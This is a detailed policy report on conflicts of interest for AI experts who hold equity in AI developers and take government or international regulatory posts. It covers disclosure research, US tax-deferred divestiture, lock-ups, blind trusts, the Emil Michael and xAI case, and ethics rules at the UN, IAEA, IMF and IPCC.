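Some AI researchers pledge to give much of their equity to charity. None of the nine parts OGE lists for the public disclosure form is specifically for such pledges. An official who has pledged 90% of a $10 million stake would report the same value band as one who plans to keep it all, because the official owns the shares until they are given away. The pledge reduces the official's personal gain from a higher share price, but the official may still care a great deal about how much the charity receives.

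### Do people correct for a conflict they know about?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. The usual reasoning is that people who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice accordingly. The best-known experiment on the subject suggests that they do not discount it enough, and that disclosure can make the advice worse.

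Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar and paid them more for accurate guesses. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance, and each received advice from another volunteer who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and only some of the estimators paired with these advisers learned about the conflict.

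Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a secret conflict suggested about $20, and those who knew the estimator would learn of their conflict suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to cancel the extra $4.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice, which offers a partial remedy. An AI agency could apply this by having a second expert with no shares in the industry assess the same model separately.

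The evidence that disclosure affects advisers is stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists a 2019 study by Sunita Sah as a successful direct replication of the 2011 work. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made people's estimates higher or less accurate. One replication is encouraging, but Sah had already worked with Cain and Loewenstein on this subject, so a replication by an unconnected group would add more.

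Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, particularly where advisers receive feedback or risk punishment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these results come from artificial settings that make it obvious the adviser is lying on purpose. This is seldom the case with real experts. A researcher who owns AI stock and reports that a model is safe may sincerely believe it, and readers have no obvious way to tell how much the shares influenced that belief.

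Reputation may limit the bias. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That could apply to private firms that test AI models, if the people who rely on the results choose the tester. It applies less well to government officials, because a developer seeking a licence cannot apply to a competing regulator.

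Disclosure can also discourage people from acquiring a conflict of interest. In experiments where advisers could refuse a conflict, they were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. This deterrent effect is a good reason to require disclosure from officials who are thinking of buying AI shares, but it does little about a researcher who received shares years ago and cannot yet sell them.

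Studies of real disclosure laws, mostly about drug companies' payments to doctors, give mixed results. Deck and Tracy review several of them. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But they cut back on generic versions as well as branded ones, so the law may have done more than reduce drug companies' influence. A later federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

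In states that published payments to doctors, payments later fell for doctors who had received less than $100 and rose for those who had received more. If AI experts reacted similarly, disclosure might persuade people with a few thousand dollars of stock to sell it and have little effect on those with millions.

### Who can act on the information?

The coin experiments test only whether the person receiving advice can correct for a conflict of interest. The participants could not replace the adviser, ask for a second opinion or tell a newspaper. A government that knows about a conflict can do all three, and outsiders can press it to act if the information is public.

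Reporters and campaign groups already use the forms this way. ProPublica collected thousands of ethics documents from the Trump administration and turned them into searchable pages such as *Casey Means*, about a nominee for surgeon general. Public Citizen's study of the Commerce Department started from the same collection. KFF Health News combined disclosure forms with tax records and published reports to add up earnings from promoting wellness in 2022 and 2023. Its total left out speaking fees and other income for which there was no public data.

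Members of Congress can also demand explanations. Auchincloss and Schiff wrote to the White House and the health secretary about Calley Means, a White House adviser. Means had co-founded TrueMed and kept a financial interest in it while helping to write health policies that the company stood to benefit from. The letter could not force him to sell, but it put the complaint on record and identified the policies at issue.

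Disclosure can help prosecutors too. Section 208 applies only to officials who know about their financial interest, and an official who listed the shares on a signed form can hardly deny knowing about them. If the official deliberately left the shares out, filing the false form may itself be a crime.

This is a good argument for public disclosure, but a much weaker one for the confidential form, which only the agency sees. If the agency decides that a panel member's AI shares do not matter, nobody outside can challenge that decision unless the agency issues a waiver or someone leaks the form. An agency that relies on part-time AI experts would need its own publication rule to get outside scrutiny, and some experts would probably decline to serve if it published their finances.

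### Two papers on AI policy

Scientific papers also influence AI policy, and their authors usually disclose conflicts of interest under journal or institutional rules rather than government ethics law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article in which seventeen researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching policies to address it.

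Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had links to for-profit companies that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks and Anyscale. In October 2024 the article gained a notice that several authors had affiliations besides their universities, but the notice did not name the companies.

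The five had not necessarily hidden these jobs, which many AI researchers would have known about. But a legislator's assistant probably would not have known, and might have read the article as the view of seventeen independent academics. Casper and colleagues opposed the article's position, so they had a reason to stress the omission. They did not show that company ties changed its conclusions, and the other twelve authors signed the same text. Still, the later notice was too vague to be useful, because readers who do not know which company is involved cannot tell which recommendations to examine more closely.

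*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly at the research organization RAND, disclosed its authors' conflicts in much more detail. Three of them worked for Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, and two of the three had co-founded it and owned equity. A fourth had co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure statement listed the recommendations that could bring each company more business, such as new standards for security testing. It also disclosed that Irregular's researchers had helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper's rankings.

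RAND gave the full statement to the peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the organizations that the recommendations might affect. It asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These reviewers were far better placed to catch bias than the estimators in the coin experiment, because they knew where to look for it, had the expertise to recognize it and could ask for changes.

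Gekker and colleagues also wrote that research shows reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know about the authors' conflicts. That claim calls for caution, because people in the coin experiments who knew about a conflict still did not fully correct for it. The statement does not include the reviewers' objections or the changes the authors made in response. It also omits co-author Nicole Nichols, whose employer, Palo Alto Networks, sells security products, although the title page lists that affiliation.

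## Can AI shares be sold or put in a blind trust?

Selling the shares is the surest way to end a conflict of interest, and an official who owns ordinary listed stock can do it in minutes. AI researchers often can't, because much of their equity is under a lock-up or is in a private company that controls when its staff may sell. A sale can also bring a tax bill of several hundred thousand dollars. US law lets many full-time officials defer that tax, but not part-time advisers or the staff of international organizations.

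### From the ethics agreement to the sale

Before the Senate votes on a nominee for a US government post, the nominee signs an ethics agreement, a letter that lists the assets they will sell and the decisions they will stay out of. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive with a great many technology investments, signed his on 20 March 2025, two months before he became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The Office of Government Ethics (2025) published the letter.

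Michael promised to sell his stakes in 33 funds and companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla, within 90 days of his confirmation. Until he sold a stake, he had to stay out of any particular matter that would affect it, as section 208 requires. He needed approval from both the Pentagon and the ethics office to change these terms.

He kept stakes in roughly 30 other companies, most of them private, and promised to step aside from matters affecting them. One was Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips. The Pentagon reasoned that stepping aside from decisions about Cerebras would not substantially limit his ability to do the job. An agency that supervised a handful of frontier developers could hardly make that argument for an official who owned shares in one of them.

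Officials must confirm in writing that they have kept the promises in their ethics agreements. The Office of Government Ethics' *Certification of Ethics Agreement Compliance* normally gives them 90 days to comply and another seven to submit the form, which the office posts online. An agreement can set a later deadline for a particular asset, which an official with locked-up shares would need, but the official must still keep every other promise within 90 days.

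### How a certificate of divestiture defers the tax

An official who sells to comply with ethics rules can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax under section 1043 of the US tax code. The steps have to come in this order:

1. The official asks for a certificate through the agency's ethics officer.
2. The director of the Office of Government Ethics issues it, if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with section 208 or a similar rule, or if a congressional committee has made the sale a condition of confirmation.
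3. The official sells the asset.
4. Within 60 days of the sale, the official puts the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds.
5. The official reports the sale to the tax authorities and elects to defer the gain.

Certificates are routine. The Office of Government Ethics' public index lists ambassadors and cabinet secretaries as well as staff of the SEC and the energy regulator. The 2025 entries are numbered up to at least 319, although a few of them are waivers.

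Suppose the example researcher takes a full-time job at a US agency and, once the lock-up ends, sells all 20,000 listed shares for $2 million. The shares cost $100,000, so the gain is $1.9 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, which combines a 20% capital gains tax with a 3.8% tax on investment income, the researcher owes $452,200.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
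| Sale price | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Federal tax due now | $452,200 | $0 |
| Money left to invest | $1,547,800 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of the new investment for tax purposes | $1,547,800 | $100,000 |

(The calculation assumes that the researcher has owned the shares for more than a year and pays the top rate on the whole gain. Lower rates on the first part of the income would reduce the bill a little, and many states would add a tax of their own.)

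The last row shows that a certificate defers the tax rather than removing it. The new index fund takes over the old shares' cost of $100,000, and the researcher pays the tax when they sell the fund. In effect, the government lends the researcher $452,200 without interest. If the fund grew by 5% a year, that money would earn about $97,000 before tax over four years of government service.

The researcher has to reinvest all the proceeds to defer the whole gain. Someone who put $1.5 million into an index fund and spent the other $500,000 on a house would owe $119,000 in tax on $500,000 of the gain.

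A certificate defers tax on capital gains only. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a Commerce Department employee has to sell shares that he got by exercising options in an employee benefit plan. The tax code treats his gain as ordinary income, so he cannot defer the tax. Many AI employees would have the same problem, because US tax law generally treats restricted stock units as pay when the shares are delivered, and also treats the profit from exercising many employee options as pay. A researcher who exercised 100,000 Anthropic options at the offer price might owe income tax on a gain of about $8 million, and a certificate would defer tax only on later growth in the shares' value.

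Officials sometimes want to keep as much stock as the ethics rules allow. FindLaw reproduces an example from the regulations in which an employee owns $25,000 of a listed stock. He can get a certificate for the whole amount, or sell $10,000 and keep the $15,000 that section 208's exemption permits. If he keeps $15,000 and the price rises, he has to sell again to get back under the limit, but the ethics office will not issue another certificate. The example researcher could also keep $15,000, or 150 shares. If the price rose from $100 to $120, they would be worth $18,000, and the researcher would have to sell 25 and pay less than $700 in tax.

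### Who cannot get a certificate

The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* allows tax deferral for officers and employees of the executive branch, federal judicial officers, and spouses and dependent children whose holdings are treated as the official's own. It expressly excludes special government employees. David Sacks was a special government employee, so he could not have deferred the tax on the crypto assets he sold. This partly supports his complaint that the job cost him money.

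Staff of international organizations also fall outside the definition because they do not work for the executive branch. An American who joined an international AI agency and sold the same shares as the researcher in the example would owe the full $452,200 for that year, even if the agency had ordered the sale. A federal employee on loan to such an agency might still qualify if US ethics rules required the sale.

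A third group loses the tax deferral by selling too early. The Code of Federal Regulations bars the ethics office from issuing a certificate for property that someone has already sold. A researcher who sold everything the week before starting a government job, to avoid a conflict, would owe $452,200, while a colleague who sold a month after starting could defer the tax. The rule is a sensible way to stop people from claiming relief for sales they would have made anyway, but it gives an advantage to officials who arrive with the conflict still in place.

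People who leave government before selling their shares also lose the tax deferral. The certificate that the Office of Government Ethics issued in 2026 to Jonathan Burke, a Treasury official, is valid only if he is still an eligible person on the day of the sale. An AI researcher who left after five months, before a six-month lock-up ended, would get no deferral.

### Shares that the owner cannot sell yet

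The example researcher's lock-up lasts six months, twice the standard time allowed for selling. If the lock-up began shortly before the appointment, the ethics officer would have to extend the deadline, and the researcher would have to stay out of decisions about the developer for about six months.

Anthropic's staged lock-up would help a little. Someone who joined the government on 1 December 2026 would reach the 90-day deadline on 1 March 2027. If Anthropic had published its 2026 results by then, that person could have sold 45% of the stock they held at the listing under the first two releases. The remaining 55% would still be a disqualifying interest for anyone with more than a small stake.

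A company and its banks can usually agree to release a shareholder from a lock-up early. This is awkward for an official, because it means accepting a valuable favour from a company the official may soon have to judge.

Private companies have even more control over the sale of their shares. In February 2026, when its shares were not yet listed, Anthropic (2026) published a notice that any sale or transfer of its stock without board approval was "void". On 12 May it added the names of eight trading platforms that it said were offering shares without authorization. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) notes that employees and early investors use such secondary markets to sell shares in private companies.

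The notice also ruled out the usual ways around a transfer limit. Investors sometimes set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold shares for several people, and trade stakes in it. Anthropic said these vehicles could not hold its stock, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic also warned the public about forward contracts, in which a shareholder is paid now and promises to deliver the shares later.

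Two of the platforms, Forge and Hiive, objected. Forge said it never moved private shares without the company's approval and was working with Anthropic to get its name off the list. Hiive said it handled only approved transfers. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) called Anthropic's move a crackdown, "at least rhetorically", and pointed out that many people who thought they owned Anthropic shares might not.

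Anthropic had ordinary reasons for these limits. Fraudsters were selling fake share certificates, and private companies generally want to know who their shareholders are. But the limits also meant that, before the listing, an official could get rid of Anthropic shares only with the consent of the company's board. Ethics rules that order officials to sell have to account for such limits, because an ethics office cannot make a private company approve the buyer.

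Staff of private developers who want to sell their shares usually wait for a tender offer. Some researchers have managed to sell in time for other work, including Collin Burns, who sold his Anthropic equity. Others, like Andrew Ho, have to wait for a public listing. An ethics officer could not set a realistic date for selling the example researcher's $500,000 of private shares, because the developer might hold a tender offer next month or not for two years, and might exclude former employees.

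The Office of Government Ethics' *Certificates of Divestiture for Conflicting Property Held in a Legal Entity*, issued to agencies in August 2025, gives guidance on some of these cases. It covers assets held through a limited liability company, private sales of assets with no ready market (such as carried interest), and sales in which the buyer pays in instalments. The guidance helps officials who have found a buyer get their certificates, but it doesn't help those who are barred from selling their shares.

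A researcher who waits for the lock-up to end before selling may by then have seen confidential test results or licence applications, and US law forbids officials to trade on non-public information they learn at work. A sale shortly before bad news would look suspicious even if the researcher had not known the news was coming. One remedy is a plan, written before the job starts, that fixes the dates and amounts of all future sales.

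### What happens to unvested equity

Companies can let a departing employee keep some unvested equity, and Michael's ethics agreement covers most of the possibilities. He would lose many of his unvested stock units and options unless the company sped up their vesting before he took office. If a company did so, for two years he had to stay out of any matter in which it was a party, even if he no longer held its shares. The same ban applied if a company extended options that would otherwise have expired three months after he left.

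The ban exists because a company might give a departing employee a large gift in the hope of gratitude later. A frontier developer could afford to give a very large one to a researcher leaving to join a licensing agency. Selling the newly vested shares would remove the financial interest, but the two-year ban would still apply.

Michael also held unvested stock in Perplexity, an AI search company where he had been a board member. The company had the right to buy the stock back within a set time after he resigned, for no more than he had paid. If it chose not to, he could keep the stock, so its decision could be worth a great deal to an incoming Pentagon official. The agreement attached no special ban to that decision, but a separate rule for Defense Department staff already barred him for two years from matters in which Perplexity was a party, because he had sat on its board. He also had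 to stay out of any particular matter that would affect his interest in the company.

### Does hedging or giving the shares away end the conflict?

An official who cannot sell might try to hedge by making a second investment that gains value when the shares lose it. The example researcher could buy the right to sell all 20,000 listed shares at $90. If the price collapsed, the researcher would lose at most $10 a share, or $200,000, plus the cost of the contract. But the researcher would still profit from any rise in the price, and so from approving the developer's next model.

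A collar limits both gains and losses. The researcher buys the right to sell at $95 and gives someone else the right to buy at $105. The researcher can then gain or lose at most $5 a share, or $100,000 in total. That is far less than $2 million, but still enough to make people doubt a licensing decision.

Only a hedge that locked in one price would remove the financial interest entirely, but US tax law treats such a hedge as a sale, so the researcher would owe tax before selling the shares. Lock-up agreements also commonly forbid hedging. Section 208's exemption for small holdings depends on the shares' market value, so 20,000 hedged shares worth $2 million would still count in full.

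No exchange sells options on private shares, so an official who holds OpenAI stock cannot hedge it that way. Betting against Anthropic's listed shares instead, on the theory that the two stocks tend to move together, would be the worst choice, because the official would then gain from any decision that helped OpenAI or hurt Anthropic.

Giving the shares to charity works much better. An outright gift ends the owner's financial interest, and in the United States the donor usually owes no capital gains tax. Michael's ethics agreement let him meet his promises to sell by giving assets to charitable remainder trusts. These trusts typically pay someone an income for a number of years and then pass what is left to a charity. He, his wife and any minor children could have no financial interest in the remainder. He kept a small financial tie to the trusts, which would pay some taxes on his behalf,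 so he promised to stay out of any matter that could affect their ability to pay.

The gift is expensive for people who want the money. The example researcher would give up about $1.55 million after tax, less the value of any tax deduction. But many AI researchers have already pledged much of their equity to charity, and fulfilling that pledge early would cost them little.

Once the charity sells the shares, the official's work can no longer affect how much it receives for them, but until then an official who cares about its mission may still hope that the price goes up. That hope would not be a financial interest under Section 208 unless the official was also an officer, director, trustee or employee of the charity. A researcher who gave $2 million of shares to a family foundation and stayed on its board would have to step aside from the same decisions as before for as long as the foundation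 kept the shares.

Transfer limits can block gifts too. Before Anthropic's listing, its staff needed the board's approval for any transfer of shares, including gifts to charity.

### Emil Michael and xAI

Emil Michael manages the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. He owned shares in one of them, xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* describes his sale of the shares, based on his ethics filings, which show that he held them through an entity called KQ Partners.

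| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael declares xAI shares worth $500,000 to $1 million |
| May 2025 | He takes office |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon gives xAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| 18 December 2025 | He receives a certificate of divestiture for the shares |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces a further agreement with xAI |
| 9 January 2026 | He sells the shares for $5 million to $25 million |

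The July contract was one of four. The others, with the same maximum value, went to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). The December agreement concerned GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said the deal would make Grok available to 3 million military and civilian staff, starting in early 2026. Grok did not join the platform until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

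IBTimes UK puts Michael's gain at $24 million, close to the most that the forms allow. Measured from the value he declared in March 2025, the gain could be anywhere from $4 million to $24.5 million. Some of it may predate his time in office. Officials are allowed to report private shares at the price they paid, so the stake could already have been worth far more than $1 million when he declared it. The filings do not identify the buyer.

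If the whole gain was a capital gain, the certificate let him postpone between about $950,000 and $5.8 million of federal tax. He received at least four other certificates in 2025, probably for the funds and listed shares he had promised to sell.

Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told reporters that the arrangement sounded "pretty weird". He argued that officials generally commit a crime if they take part in government action that benefits them financially, and that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. An official who did so, he said, would have "a very high chance of violating the criminal statute". The Pentagon did not answer detailed questions, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claim to the contrary was false.

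Much of Painter's argument is sound. Section 208 has no exemption for shares in private companies, and a contract with xAI clearly affects xAI. Michael had declared the shares, so he knew about them. But he broke the law only if he took part personally and substantially in one of these decisions, and IBTimes UK reports no specific act of his in either deal. He may have stepped aside and left both to colleagues. A dated record of his recusals would be much better evidence than Parnell's statement.

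The certificate shows that the ethics office knew about the shares and considered the sale reasonably necessary, but it did not permit him to work on xAI matters before the sale. Its date also raises the question of why the sale took until January, nearly eight months after he took office. The ethics agreement may partly explain the delay. It names neither xAI nor KQ Partners, so the 90-day deadline apparently did not apply to the shares, although his general promise to avoid conflicts did. The delay may also have been innocent, since private shares are hard to sell.

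In a letter of 2 March 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked Michael to sell any holdings that the Pentagon's contracts and investment priorities might affect, and to stay out of matters involving former employers and clients for four years. She noted that his predecessor, Heidi Shyu, had accepted a four-year ban. The agreement Michael signed 18 days later let him keep many private stakes and set the ban at two years for organizations he had worked for or helped to run and one year for former clients.

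One of those was Perplexity. In early 2026 Michael led the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026), a report by The Lever, argued that he might have a financial incentive to steer contracts away from Anthropic. Gizmodo put his Perplexity stake at $2 million to $10 million, based on the form he filed when he took office, and noted that Perplexity had no direct contract with the Defense Department. Michael later sold the stake.

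Webull's *David Sacks Slams Anthropic As 'Ruthless' Amid Pentagon Clash* reports that Sacks defended Michael on a podcast, saying that Perplexity did not compete directly with Anthropic or sell to the Pentagon, and that ethics regulators had cleared Michael's holdings. Sacks was not neutral, because a fund run by his firm, Craft Ventures, was on the list of investments Michael had promised to sell, and Sacks had faced similar accusations himself.

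Even so, he had a point about the law. Section 208 requires a direct and predictable effect, and it is hard to say whether a ban on Anthropic would help or hurt Perplexity, which has offered its customers Anthropic's models alongside others. The xAI shares raise the more serious question, because xAI was selling to the Pentagon while Michael owned part of it.

### Why a blind trust does not hide shares the owner put in

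A blind trust achieves very little for a typical AI researcher's holdings until the trustee sells them, though politicians often present it as an alternative to selling.

US ethics rules recognize only a qualified blind trust, which the Office of Government Ethics must approve in advance. The trustee is normally a bank or similar institution, and the owner may not ask what the trust holds or suggest trades. The trustee must tell the owner when the trust has disposed of an original asset or when the asset's value has fallen below $1,000. Until then, the owner has a financial interest in the asset under section 208 and must step aside from matters affecting it.

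A blind trust does not remove the conflict at first, because the owner knows what went into it. If the example researcher put the 20,000 listed shares into a trust, the researcher would still know the next day that it held $2 million of stock in that developer, and would be just as tempted to approve the developer's licence. The trust could remove the conflict only if the trustee sold the shares. The researcher could sell them directly, with the same taxable gain and without paying a trustee.

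Restricted shares are poorly suited to a blind trust. A trust's assets must be free of limits on their sale unless the ethics office approves an exception. Even with an exception, the researcher would know that the trustee could not have sold the listed shares before the lock-up ended, and could learn from the news when the private developer held its next tender offer.

The rules also recognize a qualified diversified trust, whose owner does not have to step aside because of the original assets. But no single company may make up more than 5% of the initial portfolio, and the trust cannot hold shares in companies active in the owner's main area of work. The example researcher, with 93% of the money in two AI developers, would be far from qualifying.

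A blind trust is more useful after the trustee has sold the original shares. The owner does not know what replaced them, so nobody can plausibly accuse the owner of making decisions to benefit the new investments. This is valuable to a rich official who wants to own individual stocks, but a researcher who is content with an index fund, which is already exempt, gains almost nothing from it.

Canadian law accepts blind trusts more readily. The Conflict of Interest Act gives ministers and other senior officials 120 days to divest listed shares and similar assets, either by selling them or by putting them in a blind trust. The trust satisfies this duty even if the trustee never sells the assets.

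Mark Carney put his assets in a blind trust in March 2025, around the time he became Canada's prime minister. He had chaired Brookfield Asset Management, one of the country's largest investment firms, and held stock options in it. Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the opposition, and the campaign group Democracy Watch objected that Carney knew what had gone into the trust, and so knew that policies helping Brookfield could make him richer. Carney's defenders replied that he had done what the law required well before the deadline.

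Both claims were accurate, and the government did not rely on the trust alone. In July 2025 the federal ethics commissioner published a conflict-of-interest screen, under which Carney's chief of staff and the head of the civil service keep him away from decisions involving Brookfield and about 100 related companies. This is a form of recusal, and he would have had little need for it if the trust had made him unaware of his financial interests.

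The screen also has a wide gap because Canada's law does not treat an interest in a decision of general application as a private interest. Carney can therefore still work on broad tax or energy policy that affects Brookfield along with many other companies. Under a similar law, an official with a frontier developer's shares in a blind trust might have to stay out of decisions on that developer's licence application but still be free to help write the testing rules for the whole industry.

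## What do international organizations require of staff and advisers?

International organizations write their own ethics rules, because national laws such as section 208 generally cover only a country's own officials. Permanent staff in senior or sensitive posts usually report their finances every year. Outside experts, who often work unpaid for a few weeks at a time, fill in a declaration of interests before they start. It lists their jobs, funding, shares and other ties. A researcher who joined an international AI agency could come under either system, depending on the post.

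### What UN staff have to report

UN staff may own shares, and the Staff Regulations set no dollar limit. Under the rules, a conflict of interest arises when a staff member's personal interests interfere with their duties, or with the independence and impartiality that the job requires (United Nations, 2023). Staff must tell the head of their office about an actual or possible conflict, and the UN must resolve it in its own favour. The main changes that the United Nations (2024) lists for the new edition of April 2024 concern other subjects, such as parental leave.

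The regulations also forbid staff to use what they learn at work for private gain. An inspector who sold shares in a developer after watching it fail an unpublished safety test would break that rule.

Only some staff have to report their finances. The United Nations' *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) lists those who must:

- staff at grade D-1, the lower of two director grades, and above
- staff who mainly handle purchasing or investments, or who see confidential information about them
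- the Ethics Office's own staff

Heads of UN bodies can require other people to file as well. Filers report for their spouses and dependent children too. The 2006 bulletin that governs the programme sets the reporting threshold for assets at $10,000, ten times the threshold on the US forms.

In 2025, 5,492 people had to file financial disclosures. About 2,800 of them worked for the Secretariat (the UN's central staff) or its peacekeeping operations, roughly 8% of a workforce of 35,231. An AI inspector below director level would not have to file unless the head of the agency added inspectors to the list. A US inspector at the same level would probably have to file.

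An outside contractor reviews the forms. PricewaterhouseCoopers won the original contract in 2006, and under it not even the Ethics Office saw what staff had filed, according to UN-Habitat's *Public Disclosure Policy*. Each year the UN picks a random sample of about 5% of filers, who must supply third-party documents for every item they listed. This check is stronger than in the US, where reviewers normally take the entries at face value. A researcher who left out some private shares would still have a good chance of escaping notice, because few filers are sampled and documents for the listed items would not reveal a missing one.

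The Ethics Office reviews declarations from candidates and new appointees for the most senior posts. It did 50 of these reviews in 2025. An early review would be especially useful to an AI agency, which could learn before signing a contract that a candidate's shares were under a lock-up.

The regulations keep the statements confidential, but the UN invites its top officials to publish a summary. In 2025, 129 of the 146 eligible officials took part, the highest rate since the scheme began in 2007. Fourteen declined, citing security, privacy, or cultural or personal reasons, and three did not reply. Officials may take part without listing their assets, because the United Nations' *Public Disclosure* (2025) provides summaries only for participants "who chose to disclose their interests".

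### What the UN does about a conflict

Staff must formally step aside from a matter that might create a conflict, unless the Secretary-General authorizes otherwise. They must also carry out any remedy the organization prescribes, which can include selling an investment. A UN factsheet, *Conflicts of interest*, assigns the head of the management department the power to deal with a matter despite a conflict in exceptional circumstances. This is the closest UN equivalent to a US waiver. But the staff rule on recusal sets no test for granting an exception and does not require exceptions to be published, so an outsider could not check one as Kathleen Clark checked the David Sacks waivers.

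The 2025 reviews found 201 potential conflicts among 166 people, about 3% of filers. Seventy concerned finances, 92 outside activities and 35 family or personal relationships. The UN made 237 recommendations in response, 104 of them about finances. They included recusal, resignation from outside posts and selling investments, but the published totals do not separate sales from recusals.

Seventy financial conflicts among nearly 5,500 filers is a low rate, about one for every 78 people. This rate is a poor guide to what an AI agency should expect, because most UN officials do not regulate companies and have not worked for one that paid them in shares. An agency that hired 50 former employees of frontier developers might easily find 40 conflicts in its first week.

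### Nuclear inspectors and IMF economists

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI agency, has separate staff regulations, which its Board of Governors makes. Its Statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as IAEA officials. The Statute does not mention shares. Its drafters were evidently more worried about inspectors who served a government than about inspectors who owned part of a reactor company. States own or tightly control many of the sites the IAEA inspects.

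Governments also have a say in who inspects them. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA proposes each inspector to the country concerned. If the country objects, the IAEA has to suggest someone else, and its board can take up the matter if repeated refusals hinder inspections. A government could use a similar power to turn away an AI inspector who owned shares in a foreign competitor, without having to prove bias. It could also use an inspector's shares as an excuse to reject someone it feared would be too effective.

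The International Monetary Fund (IMF) faces a problem closer to that of AI shares, because its economists learn things that can move markets. Its code of conduct forbids speculative short-term trading in gold and foreign currencies, and senior staff report their finances each year. An AI agency that copied the trading ban would stop inspectors from buying and selling a developer's shares within days. It would still allow the example researcher to keep $2 million of stock for years while helping to regulate the company that issued it.

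### Why dismissal is usually the worst penalty

A US official who breaks section 208 can go to prison, but an official of an international organization who did the same thing would normally face only a disciplinary process. This is because national conflict-of-interest laws rarely cover such officials, and they have immunity for their official acts.

Immunity exists so that governments cannot use arrests or lawsuits to influence an organization's work. A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities gives most staff immunity only for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Under the Staff Regulations, immunity does not excuse staff from obeying local law or meeting their private obligations. The Secretary-General alone decides whether immunity applies and whether to waive it. The convention requires a waiver if immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not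 harm the UN's interests.

Signing a report that clears a model is an official act, so immunity would probably protect an inspector who signed one while owning the developer's shares. Selling those shares after reading a secret test result is a private transaction, so ordinary insider trading law may well apply. Prosecutors would still have difficulty proving what the inspector knew and when, because the evidence would be in the agency's files, which they could not search without its consent. The Secretary-General and assistant secretaries-general have full diplomatic immunity, so courts might be unable to try them even for a private trade unless the UN waived that immunity.

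The United Nations' *Disciplinary measures* lists penalties ranging from written censure through fines, suspension and demotion to dismissal. The penalty must be proportionate, and staff can challenge it before the UN Dispute Tribunal and then an appeals tribunal. The UN's *Introduction to Compendium of disciplinary measures* includes conflicts of interest and unauthorized outside activities among the types of case that have led to sanctions. The UN can also punish staff for conduct in their private lives. In one case it summarizes, it waived an employee's immunity and treated a failure to meet private legal obligations under Swiss law as misconduct.

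The threat of dismissal probably would not deter someone with a large stake. If approval of a new model raised the example researcher's listed shares by 20%, the researcher would gain $400,000, probably more than a year's salary. The UN can make staff repay losses that they cause through wilful, reckless or grossly negligent misconduct, but a biased inspection could enrich the inspector without causing the organization a loss. A fine might recover some of the gain, but losing the job would be a modest penalty for someone who owned $10 million of stock and could return to industry at any time. An agency without prosecutors therefore has more reason than a national government to remove the financial interest before the work starts.

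### Why the climate panel adopted a policy for volunteers

The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) sets separate conduct rules for outside experts who carry out missions for the UN. Bodies that assess scientific evidence usually have their own policies, and the new UN scientific panel on AI has one too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which relies on hundreds of volunteer scientists to write its reports, had no such policy for most of its history.

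The 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and critics questioned the business ties of the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri. In 2010 these controversies led the UN and the IPCC to ask the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The council recommended a rigorous conflict of interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, from the chair to the authors. The panel adopted a policy in May 2011 and added procedures, a disclosure form and a committee that November, according to IPCC (2018).

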